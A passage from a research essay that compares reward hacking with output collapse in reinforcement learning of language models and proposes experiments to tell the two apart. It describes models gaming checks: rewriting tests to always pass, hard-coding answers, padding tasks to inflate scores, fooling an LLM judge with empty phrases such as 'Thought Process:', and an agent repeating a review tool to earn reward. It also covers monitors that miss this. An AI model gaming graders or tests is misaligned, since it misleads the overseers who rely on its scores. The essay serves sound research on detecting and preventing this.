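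To label an episode, a program replays the recorded actions and then undoes the effect of one loophole on the final state. In the first episode, there is nothing to undo because the agent entered evidence for its orders, so the score stays at 1. In the second, the program clears the three unsupported completion marks, which gives a score of 3/6. In the third, it puts the missing orders back on the list, and the score drops from 3/3 to 3/6. A gold measure of progress would show the same gap in all three episodes, but only this repair shows which gaps came from a known loophole.

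This distinction matters because honest mistakes can be common. In 60 unscripted episodes from an 8-billion-parameter model, 12 exploits raised the score, but 29 honest failures also scored above their real progress. Flagging every such gap would have produced more false alarms than correct detections.

If the score falls after a repair, the loophole inflated it, though, as Kezendirane notes, the agent might have used the loophole out of confusion. If the score does not fall, that loophole did not inflate it, but the score may still be wrong. In the first episode, the agent gets a perfect score with only half the orders correct because the scorer never checks the quantities entered. Training on this score could make careless entries more common, which would be proxy overfitting even though the episode counts as an honest failure under the repair test. A further repair that made the scorer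 check every entry would lower all three scores to 0.5.

The method also misses loopholes that nobody has listed. Suppose an agent has completed two of four required orders, for a score of 0.5. If it adds two unrelated orders and completes them, its score rises to 4/6, or 0.67. Restoring missing orders and clearing unsupported marks would not change that score. Removing the unrelated orders would bring it back to 0.5, but only an investigator who had thought of this loophole would try that.

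AI monitors did not reliably fill this gap. In 25 scripted episodes that used the trick, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite usually described the extra work accurately but never called it manipulation. A smaller Llama model flagged all 25, but each time it wrongly claimed that the agent had removed required orders. Counterfactual repair also needs a complete log and an environment that can replay it. Both are available for many software agents, but an essay has no simple equivalent of putting an order back on a list.

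### Setting the grader against other authorities

A model might also behave well only because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI call this *reward-seeking*. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test for it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

They fine-tune two copies of the same model on invented articles, textbooks and other documents. The documents for one copy imply that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy imply the reverse. The other authority may be the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. The researchers then give both copies the same programming tasks and calculate

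$$\text{grader gap} = r_1 - r_2,$$

where $r_1$ is how often the first copy uses comprehensions rather than loops, and $r_2$ is how often the second copy does.

For example, if the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the other authority has a negative gap. The test needs two fine-tuned copies because reading about comprehensions could make any model use them more often, but an equal increase in both copies leaves the gap unchanged. Naming an opposing authority addresses another possible explanation, that the model assumes users want whatever the grader rewards.

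The researchers applied the test to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between the other authorities stayed close to zero. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did.

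To check the measure, they tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. On comprehensions, its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model showed a much smaller increase, which fits Redwood's view that it had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. Because the unmodified model also had a gap, a positive result does not identify a model as a reward hacker.

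The test measures a model's disposition, not the quality of its outputs. A large gap does not show that any response was wrong, because a program with a comprehension can be just as correct as one with a loop. A reward-seeking model may give excellent answers if the grader is accurate. A gap near zero does not rule out proxy overfitting either. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to add a command that skips difficult tests, without considering what the grader rewards. The gap would not reveal this habit, but an impossible task might. The test also requires fine-tuning, so an outside investigator who sees only a model's outputs cannot run it.

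### What happens when a collapsed model is right

A model that always gives the same correct answer should pass all the quality tests. Its rule about red cars still holds after renaming, and it still outperforms the reference model after decoration is removed. It stops at an impossible task, even if always in the same words, and its score does not rely on a loophole that could be repaired. Its grader gap could take almost any value, because each fine-tuned copy might repeat a single program whether or not the two copies agree.

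Models also differ in how varied their cheating is, which a cheating rate does not measure. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 made substantial use of four methods, including special treatment for the tested inputs and objects written to compare as equal to any value. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their exploits. These figures compare broad methods across different tasks, so they do not establish how varied a model's answers to one task would be.

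Investigators can diagnose both failures by measuring diversity before and after an altered test removes accepted errors. The table shows both measurements for the opening example, assuming the test rejects all three accepted errors and no correct answers. Diversity is again the chance that two responses differ.

| Run | Share of accepted responses that survive | Diversity of accepted responses | Diversity of survivors |
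|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no failure) | 2/3 | 0.81 | 2/3 |
| 2 (proxy overfitting) | 1/3 | 0.81 | 2/3 |
| 3 (output collapse) | 2/3 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 4 (both) | 1/3 | 0.52 | 2/3 |

The share of accepted responses that survives the test separates runs 1 and 3 from runs 2 and 4, and the diversity of accepted responses separates runs 1 and 2 from runs 3 and 4. PCMD is the diversity of the surviving responses. A less thorough test would make the diagnosis less certain. If it missed one of the three errors in run 2, 5/9 of the accepted responses would survive, although only 1/3 are correct. As long as the test never rejects a correct answer, the share that is correct cannot exceed the share that survives.

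## Which training experiments would separate the two?

An altered test combined with a diversity measure can show which failures a finished policy has, but not what caused them. Suppose a policy keeps returning one wrong program that its test suite accepts. Training may have favoured that program because the flawed suite rewarded it, or training may have narrowed the policy's answers for unrelated reasons and happened to settle on a wrong one. To find out which happened, researchers have to train the same model several times, changing one suspected cause at a time.

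### Two factors and four cells

The first factor is the reward, which comes from either an exact checker or a leaky one that accepts certain known errors. The second is the pressure to concentrate, which researchers can vary by using either standard RLVR or a version that preserves solution modes. All four combinations use the same starting model, prompts and number of training steps.

This design combines approaches from published experiments, which have varied either the reward or the pressure to concentrate outputs. None of the experiments described below varied both.

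Only one checker sets the reward in each cell, but researchers should run both on every response. They can then compare the four cells on five outcomes: the proxy score (the leaky checker's acceptance rate), true correctness, the hacked share, PCMD, and the same pairwise measure among accepted errors. They need the last one because PCMD misses a collapse onto a wrong answer, as in run 4.

### Changing the reward: leaks in a real test suite

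Each programming problem in MBPP has about three tests. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used the two sets of tests to vary only the reward.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps. In the leaky arm, programs earned the reward by passing the original tests. In the hardened arm, they earned it by passing the added tests. Each arm had five runs with different random seeds. Before seeing the results, Zhang preregistered the hypothesis and method for the main analysis. The hypothesis was that training with the leaky suite would lower accuracy on 292 held-out problems, scored by the added tests, by less than 1.5 percentage points.

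| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Training reward, leaky arm minus hardened arm | +8.37 points |
| Held-out accuracy, hardened arm minus leaky arm | +0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74) |
| Accepted programs that failed the added tests (leaky arm) | 14.5% in the first quarter of training, 15.2% in the last |
| The same share on problems with known leaks | 45.9%, against 2.1% on the others |

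The hypothesis held. The leak inflated the score, but accuracy on held-out MBPP problems rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points in both arms and the hacked share did not grow measurably, so this is not a clear case of proxy overfitting. A small loss remains possible, because the experiment could not reliably detect a true loss of about 0.2 to 1.5 points.

Zhang located the leaks before training by sampling 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and checking which passed only the original tests. The per-problem results predicted where accepted errors would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A researcher could use the same check, which takes little compute, to choose prompts for the leaky cells.

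However, the hardened suite also failed programs that were not wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the added tests and found that only 47.6% were wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. A study that treated the added tests as the truth would therefore have counted about twice as many errors as there were.

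Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, gave similar results during training. When Zhang ran both for 800 steps with three seeds, the share of errors still did not grow. This is good evidence that the share does not grow for deepseek-coder-1.3b, but the test on Llama-3.2-1B would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

The experiment gives only weak evidence about diversity. On the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs had different code, but different code can make the same mistake, and Zhang found that the errors on such problems had a characteristic wrong output. A test of output collapse would need to group the programs by what they do.

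### A trick that works on every problem

In MBPP, a wrong program that passes one problem's tests is usually no use on the next problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a flaw that a model can exploit on every problem. The task is Countdown, the number game also used in ModeBench. The model returns two files, one with its answer and one with the test. It can earn the training reward by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test to always pass. The true reward, which is never used in training, checks the answer against the original numbers and target.

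One experiment tested whether reward hacking comes from reinforcement learning alone or from earlier training. The researchers first applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) directly to eight models, and two learned to cheat. Before RLVR on the other six, they added supervised fine-tuning on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. Some of these models then cheated heavily during RLVR. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a cheating rate of 96% in the final evaluation, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

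In a further comparison, the researchers removed the cheating solutions, repeated the fine-tuning, and ran the same RLVR on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model almost never cheated, and its true reward reached about 0.78. The test had the same flaw both times, so the flaw alone was not enough to make this model cheat.

The researchers also varied the proportion of cheating examples while keeping the dataset at 2,000. With 5% cheating examples, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a cheating rate of about 19%, compared with roughly 45% to 52% at higher proportions. Yet the same model had cheated about 60% of the time after RLVR with no cheating examples. Fine-tuning on mostly honest solutions may have helped it earn the reward honestly, in which case varying the proportion changed more than the model's tendency to cheat.

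Countdown-Code cleanly separates the proxy reward from the true reward, but these comparisons vary the starting model, not the checker. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) comes closer to varying the reward factor in the two-by-two design. It used the same environment to train one model on the proxy and another on the true reward, and the first quickly learned to exploit the proxy.

Khalifa and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning followed by RLVR caused "a form of mode collapse around the hacking strategy". Their evidence is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely token, but 85.0% of the time at a temperature of 1. Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 60% of the time at both settings. This is weak evidence of collapse, because a fully collapsed policy would behave the same way at both settings, and both models used a single kind of cheat almost every time.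 Measuring the variety of accepted errors before and after RLVR would test the suggestion directly.

The type of error in the leaky cells matters as much as how common it is. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic and built different errors into an otherwise exact checker. Moderate random errors only slowed learning. But when the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", correctness levelled off too low, and when the word was "python", correctness fell almost to zero. (This is what the paper means by "collapse", which does not refer to diversity.)

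The difference came from what the model learned to do along with the word. It could write "Certainly!" and still solve the problem properly, but to include "python" it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues also found that a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer did less damage than one that accepted them on only one side, even though the one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers. The leaky cells should therefore use a specified pattern of errors, and ideally researchers would repeat the design with a second pattern.

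### Changing the pressure to concentrate

Researchers need a way to preserve modes without changing the reward. Mode replay, from *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, fits because the checker still gives every accepted answer the same reward. It is a better choice than a variety bonus, which would change the reward, or a KL penalty, which would limit both the growth of accepted errors and the loss of variety.

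When the model first finds a new correct mode for a training prompt, the method stores one example. It later trains on the stored examples by minimising

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T_i}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(y_i)}.$$

Here m is the number of modes stored for the prompt, $y_i$ is the example of mode i, $T_i$ is its length in tokens, and $\pi(y_i)$ is its probability under the policy. Each mode contributes once, however often the model has produced it.

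Suppose a policy gives one correct answer a probability of 0.9, another 0.05, and wrong answers the remaining 0.05. In the simple model with a separate weight for each answer, ordinary training raises the common answer's weight 18 times as fast as the rare one's. If the stored examples have equal length, replay lowers the common answer's weight at a rate proportional to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and raises the rare answer's weight at a rate proportional to 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. This continues until each correct answer has a probability of 0.5.

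In tests on three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using all five ModeBench domains and five seeds, replay on average raised both diversity and the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts. On harder graph-colouring problems, for example, adding replay to Dr.GRPO raised the effective number of correct modes from 1.04 to 1.55 for the smallest model.

For the smallest model, replay combined with MaxRL raised success within eight attempts by 90% compared with Dr.GRPO, and gave 1.9 times as many effective modes. These are the largest reported gains, but they can't be attributed to replay alone because the comparison also changes the training method.

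Replay also gives the model extra training on correct answers, which could improve accuracy even if it did nothing for variety. A control version rehearsed each mode in proportion to how often the model had found it. Rehearsing all modes equally still preserved more diversity, with about 0.6 more modes per prompt in graph colouring, while correctness across all domains was about the same. The frequency-weighted version is therefore a better comparison for the two-by-two design than training with no replay, because it does the same amount of extra training as equal rehearsal but doesn't counteract a mode's early lead.

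### What should each cell show?

Countdown would suit the combined experiment because Countdown-Code already provides a test that the model can tamper with and an exact check of the answer, and ModeBench can sort correct expressions into modes. Researchers would still need to define modes for the accepted errors, such as rewriting the test or changing the target.

In the table, "standard" can mean training with no replay or with frequency-weighted replay. If the causes are separate, the leak affects the hacked share but not PCMD, and preserving modes affects PCMD but not the hacked share.

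| Cell | If the causes are separate | If they interact |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, standard | Score and correctness rise; hacked share falls; PCMD falls | Same |
| Exact, mode-preserving | Score and correctness rise; hacked share falls; PCMD holds up | Same |
| Leaky, standard | Score rises more than correctness; hacked share stays high or grows; PCMD falls as with the exact checker; accepted errors narrow too | One answer takes over each prompt, so the hacked share moves towards 0 or 1; PCMD may fall more or less than with the exact checker |
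| Leaky, mode-preserving | Score, correctness and hacked share match the leaky standard cell; PCMD and variety among errors hold up | Hacked share and correctness differ from the leaky standard cell |

To measure an interaction in any outcome Y, researchers can calculate

$$(Y_{\text{leaky, preserving}} - Y_{\text{leaky, standard}}) - (Y_{\text{exact, preserving}} - Y_{\text{exact, standard}}).$$

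If preserving modes raises PCMD by 0.4 with the exact checker and by 0.1 with the leaky one, the interaction is −0.3.

There is good reason to expect an interaction. Suppose a policy starts with probabilities of 0.3 for an accepted error, 0.2 for a correct answer and 0.5 for a rejected error. In the simple model of standard training, the hacked share rises from 60% to about 83% by the time acceptance reaches 99%, because the accepted error started out more likely than the correct answer. On a second prompt with those two probabilities swapped, the hacked share falls from 40% to about 17%. The average over both prompts stays at 50%, so researchers should examine each prompt as well as the average.

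Replay can also change the hacked share. If a leaky checker is used to select what to store, the buffer will include wrong outputs that the checker accepted, and rehearsing each stored mode equally will pull the hacked share towards the fraction of stored modes that are wrong. In the opening example this fraction is one half, so replay would raise the hacked share in run 1 and lower it in run 2. A programming problem might have one correct behaviour and 20 wrong ones that pass the tests, in which case replay would mostly rehearse errors.

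Using the exact checker to fill the buffer would avoid this but would give the leaky cells information about correctness. A fair test of the second factor should use the same checker to set the reward and fill the buffer. A separate arm with a buffer filled by the exact checker could then show how much that information helps.

### Training on random rewards

Some gains in RLVR do not depend on which responses the checker accepts. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained models with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Without this control, a researcher might have credited the checker with the whole improvement. The gain largely disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

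Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This might strengthen what the model already tends to do. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the resulting bias is too small to teach the model anything useful. They also found gains in Llama and QwQ models.

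Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. The Llama result conflicts with Chen and colleagues' results for Llama. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the cause is still unsettled.

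The prompt can also affect the outcome. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with random rewards on strings of meaningless tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a maths problem. The results differed sharply between the two, although the rewards contained no information about correctness in either case.

A random-reward arm can also help study output collapse. Chen and colleagues found that clipping lowers entropy even when rewards are random, so the update rule alone might reduce a model's variety. The best control would shuffle the leaky checker's verdicts among the responses to each prompt, which keeps the number of rewarded responses the same but removes the link between a response and its reward. If PCMD falls as much with shuffled verdicts as with real ones, the checker's verdicts do not explain the loss of variety.

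### Selecting responses without training

Best-of-n against the leaky checker measures the effect of the checker's errors without changing the model's weights. For a single prompt, choosing at random among the accepted responses raises acceptance but does not change the hacked share or PCMD. In the opening example, best-of-3 raises acceptance from 0.6 to 0.94 and correctness from 0.3 to 0.47. Training did better than best-of-3 in run 1, where correctness reached 0.6, and worse in run 2, where it reached only 0.3.

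Across several prompts, selection can raise the hacked share of passes without any learning. Suppose the model passes an easy prompt 90% of the time, always correctly, and a hard one 10% of the time, and nine in ten of the hard prompt's passes are errors. The hacked share across both prompts is 9%. With best-of-8, the model almost always passes the easy prompt and passes the hard one 57% of the time, so the hacked share rises to 33%. If training produces the same increase, the model might not have learned to exploit anything new.

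Zhang made a similar check by sampling the untrained models on 11 problems with persistent errors. For 9 of the 11, among programs that passed only the original tests, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common before training as after. This suggests the leaky suite mostly selected mistakes the models already made. Zhang also cites Zhou (2026), who found that best-of-n alone could reproduce the inflated scores seen when training against an AI judge.

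*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) shows how strong selection can be without a language model. A search over ready-made answer templates reached an average reward of 0.97 from a buggy maths checker, but a stricter checker accepted only 15% of the answers. When the strict checker set the reward, the average reward and the strict checker's acceptance rate were both 76%. The template pool already contained answers designed to trigger the bugs, so the experiment shows that search can find such answers in the pool, but not how often a language model would produce them.

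### How many runs, and compared at what point?

Small differences early in training can decide which answer takes over, so one run per cell is not enough. With five pairs of runs, all five differences will favour the predicted arm by chance about 3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for three pairs. Sampling more responses from each run does not help, because responses from one run share the same training history.

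Estimating an interaction takes more runs than estimating the gap between two arms with the same precision. Zhang's 90% intervals for that gap extended about 0.6 to 0.8 points on either side. An interaction is the difference between two such gaps, so with independent runs its interval would be about 1.4 times as wide. Matching the original precision would take about ten runs per cell instead of five.

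Researchers should calculate diversity within each run before averaging. If five runs each settle on a different correct answer, PCMD is 0 in every run, but pooling their outputs would give a healthy-looking 0.8.

Comparing methods after equal training time can be unfair, since one may learn faster. Researchers can instead compare policies with the same proxy score or the same KL divergence, but these two comparisons can give opposite rankings. Suppose one method raises acceptance in the opening example to 0.9, spreads probability evenly within each group of answers, and reaches a correctness of 0.5. A second method moves in a straight line from the reference model to run 3, where a single correct answer dominates.

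| Point of comparison | Correctness, even method | Correctness, narrowing method |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| KL divergence of 0.23 nats | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The narrowing method looks better at equal acceptance because more of its accepted answers are correct. It looks worse at equal KL divergence because concentrating on one answer accounts for much of that divergence, and its acceptance has reached only 0.74 by that point. Comparing methods at equal proxy score is better for measuring how much of an apparent improvement is real, while comparing them at equal KL divergence is better for measuring what a method achieves within a fixed distance from the reference model.

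Researchers should save frequent checkpoints in the four-cell experiment and report correctness, hacked share and both diversity measures against each scale. They must use the leaky checker to compute the proxy score in every cell, including those where the exact checker sets the reward, so that a score of 0.9 means the same thing in each.

d'Aliberti and colleagues made a third kind of comparison, between replay and a KL penalty at equal diversity. On average, replay gave the model a better chance of success within eight attempts. The KL penalty did better on the Python and ingredient problems, where the starting model's correct answers were already varied.

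### How far do the results carry over to writing?

These experiments work because a program can decide exactly which answers are correct and, in ModeBench, which ones are the same. A program can't do either for most stories or essays. A learned reward model also rarely gives two good stories exactly the same score, so the best policy may produce only a narrow range of outputs. Showing that the two causes are separate in Countdown would therefore not show that they are separate in writing.

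Even the evidence of transfer between coding tasks is limited. After training on Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was tested on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It hard-coded answers or otherwise cheated in 38% of the programs that passed the visible tests, up from 3% before any of this training. On harder programming problems from LeetCode, the rate after training was 14%. An AI monitor identified the cheating, and its judgements had moderate to substantial agreement with those of human reviewers. Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour spreads beyond code.

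To vary the reward in a writing experiment, researchers could treat a large reward model as the gold measure of quality, as Gao and colleagues did. They would train some models on the gold score alone and others on the gold score plus a deliberate flaw, such as a bonus for a confident tone. Comparing the two groups would isolate the effect of the flaw, though human readers would still have to check whether the gold score tracked quality.

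Preserving modes would be harder to adapt to stories. Rehearsing one example of a graph colouring preserves most of what matters about that solution, because there are only a few ways to write it. A plot can be told in many ways, so rehearsing one story per plot might teach the model to reproduce those stories. Researchers would need several stories for each plot and a measure of variety that they had not used to choose them.

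## What if both failures occur, and which remedy fits which?

Outside controlled experiments, a developer often has only one training run to explain, and both failures may have occurred in it, as in run 4 of the opening example. Two published training runs ended in much the same way.

### An agent that stopped making slides

Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to make slide presentations. The model had up to 35 turns per presentation. On each turn it called one of 14 tools, which could search the web, create a slide or review the deck, among other things. The reward for each step was

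$$r_{\text{step}} = (Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}) + r_{\text{action}},$$

where Q is a quality score for the deck so far. The second term was +0.01 for a successful call, −0.02 for a failed one and +0.1 for successfully finalising the deck. The review tool reported success whatever state the deck was in, so the model could earn 0.01 by reviewing an empty one.

| Training steps | Average training reward | Behaviour at the end of this period |
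|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.95 | not reported |
| 150–199 | −0.66 | completed 46 of 48 decks, average quality 0.724 |
| 250–299 | −0.38 | two useful actions, then 33 reviews; quality 0 |
| 500–1,000 | −0.08 to −0.13 | 35 reviews and no slides; quality 0 |

The training reward kept improving while the agent stopped making slides. The reward was negative because the training code also subtracted one point for a failed call and two points for output it could not read. By step 1,000, the agent earned 35 × 0.01 = 0.35 per presentation for doing nothing useful.

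Kumar and Arunachalam describe this as reward hacking that drove mode collapse. They blame the bonus, the lack of a KL penalty, and the use of only two responses per group. The group size matters because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. With two responses, the better one counts as +1 and the worse one as −1, however small the difference. Suppose creating a slide succeeds 40% of the time, with a reward of 0.11 for success and −0.02 for failure. Its average reward is 0.032, about three times that of a review. Yet it loses 60% of its comparisons with a review, so training makes reviews more common.

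The bonus alone doesn't fully explain the endless reviewing. Finishing a deck of quality 0.72 in 22 turns would earn about 1 under the step reward, nearly three times as much as 35 reviews, so endless reviewing was never the best policy. The penalty for failure was one point, a hundred times the bonus, so a review would still have been the safest call if the developers had removed only the bonus. The researchers recommend a KL penalty and a penalty for calling tools that only report status, but they did not test either.

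At step 300 the rewards still varied a good deal because remnants of the original model's behaviour survived, and the highest rewards came from successful reviews. The researchers also mistook this variation at first for healthy variety in behaviour. Counting the tool calls would have exposed the problem immediately.

### A phrase that fools the judge

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, report a similar collapse in a question-answering model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge whether each response matched a reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the trained model's responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". The judge accepted about 90% of the trained model's responses.

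The judge's flaw explains why real answers disappeared, but it does not fully explain why a single phrase replaced them. On GSM8K, the same judge accepted "Thought process:" 90.9% of the time, "Solution" 90.5% and a bare colon 90.8%. A policy that alternated among these would have received almost the same reward. One phrase could have taken over because the policy happened to produce it more often early in training. Small differences in acceptance could also have had this effect if the KL penalty was weak.

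The judge needed fixing first, because if the developers had noticed only the repetition and added a method that preserves modes, the model might have ended up alternating between a dozen empty openings. Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 existing training examples. The 7-billion-parameter judge they trained on this data accepted each of ten empty responses at most 2.9% of the time on each of five question sets. It agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

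A larger judge would not have been a reliable fix. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the empty responses 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary 7-billion-parameter version. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced the larger model's acceptance rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero, but judges often need the question for less clear-cut tasks. These tests used fixed phrases, and a policy trained against a repaired judge might learn new phrases that fool it.

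### OpenAI's goblins

A flawed reward can also make one small feature more common without narrowing the rest of the output. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The pattern became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

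The first clue was that most goblin mentions came from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which had instructions to be playful. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so these were about 78 times as frequent per response there as elsewhere. The investigators then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with those words higher.

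OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when the instructions were absent. The investigators also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. They concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy training to other outputs, and that developers could strengthen it by reusing those outputs as training examples.

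Comparing outputs from the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks call for goblins. It does not show that the word itself raised the reward, because responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. Swapping "goblin" for a neutral word and scoring the response again would test this. The evidence for the spread is weaker, since OpenAI does not report a training run without the Nerdy reward. Mentions fell after the company retired the personality in March 2026, but most of them had been in Nerdy responses, so they would probably have fallen whatever had happened in training.

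Whether this counts as output collapse depends on whether we compare whole responses or only their metaphors. An answer about tax and one about astronomy remain different even if both mention a goblin, so the responses as a whole had not collapsed. The imagery in the metaphors may well have narrowed, but OpenAI gives no measure of its variety and no absolute rate of goblin mentions. A practical test is to remove the repeated feature and see whether the remaining text is as varied as before. If it is, the problem is better described as a narrow form of proxy overfitting. The summary template that began "The article discusses" is closer to collapse because it fixed the order of the whole summary.

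The remedy depends on which failure has occurred. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures, and it filtered creature words out of the training data. A bonus for varied vocabulary might only have led the model to mention more of the raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that the investigators also found.

### What the order of events can show

A developer who saves frequent checkpoints may be able to see which failure came first. If correctness stops rising with the score while answers are still varied, collapse did not start the problem. If answers become less varied while correctness and the score are still rising together, the loss of variety probably did not start with the model exploiting a flaw in the score.

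However, one cause can appear to produce the two failures in either order, depending on how the developer measures variety. Suppose a policy gives 100 equally likely responses, half of them correct, and then starts to use one empty phrase that the judge always accepts. The judge makes no other mistakes.

| Share of responses using the phrase | Score | Correctness | Effective number | Chance that two responses differ |
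|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 55 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.75 |

The phrase caused the declines in both quality and variety, and they began at the same moment, but which seems to have come first depends on how variety is measured. When the phrase reaches 10% of responses, correctness has dropped by a tenth. The effective number of distinct responses has dropped by nearly half, so on that measure variety seems to have fallen first. The chance that two responses differ has dropped by only about 1%, so on that measure quality seems to have fallen first.

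The timing of measurements can also mislead. Kumar and Arunachalam report the slide agent's quality at steps 200 and 300, and both failures developed between those steps. Detecting a small fall in correctness can also take hundreds of audits, while measuring repetition needs no labels. A developer may therefore notice the loss of variety first, even if it began later.

Even if one failure clearly came first, that does not prove it caused the second, because a third factor, such as overly large updates, could cause both at different speeds. A better test is to return to a checkpoint from before the decline and continue training in several branches, changing one thing in each. From step 200 of the slide agent's training, one branch could stop rewarding reviews, and another could compare eight responses at a time instead of two. If the agent kept making slides in only one branch, that would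 be much stronger evidence of the cause than the original timeline.

### Matching remedies to causes

Better tests, retrained judges and audits address proxy error because they change which responses earn the reward. Remedies for concentration, such as mode replay and distribution matching, change how training divides probability among the rewarded responses. Distribution matching trains the policy towards a chosen spread of answers, such as the spread found in a survey.

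A third, reward rescaling, pays more for rarer answers. For example, an accepted answer with probability π(y) could earn a reward of 1/π(y) instead of 1. In the simple model with a separate weight for each answer, the weight of an accepted answer then changes at the rate

$$1 - m\,\pi(y),$$

where m is the number of accepted answers. If there are two, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the rates are −0.8 and +0.9. The change stops when each has a probability of 0.5.

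None of these three remedies can separate correct answers from accepted errors without better labels. The table shows the effect of each kind of remedy on runs 3 and 4 from the opening example, which have the same acceptance rate and effective number of answers. The four rejected answers stay at 0.025 each throughout.

| Change | Run 3: correctness | Run 3: effective number | Run 4: correctness | Run 4: effective number |
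|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Spread evenly over accepted answers, same checker | 0.45 | 7.3 | 0.45 | 7.3 |
| Exact checker, same odds between correct answers | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Exact checker and even spread | 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 3.7 |

Spreading probability evenly makes run 3 less accurate because it makes accepted errors more common. An exact checker raises correctness in run 3 to 0.9 but makes the collapse worse, because the dominant correct answer gains the probability that the errors lose. As in the ModeBench experiments, it does not restore the other correct answers. In run 4, probability was still evenly divided among the correct answers, so an exact checker is enough.

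The developer therefore needs to know both how often the model is correct and how varied its correct answers are before choosing a remedy. In Run 3, two of the correct answers have a probability of zero. Reward rescaling cannot bring back an answer the policy never produces, so training would need stored examples or examples from another source.

The two kinds of remedy overlap when a reward error favours a narrow range of outputs. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, found such an error in the reward model used to train an image generator, which favoured smooth, glossy pictures. Training with Flow-GRPO, an existing method, raised the reward model's score but narrowed the range of artistic styles and lowered accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt describes.

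| Generator | Reward-model score | Style coverage | GenEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.663 |
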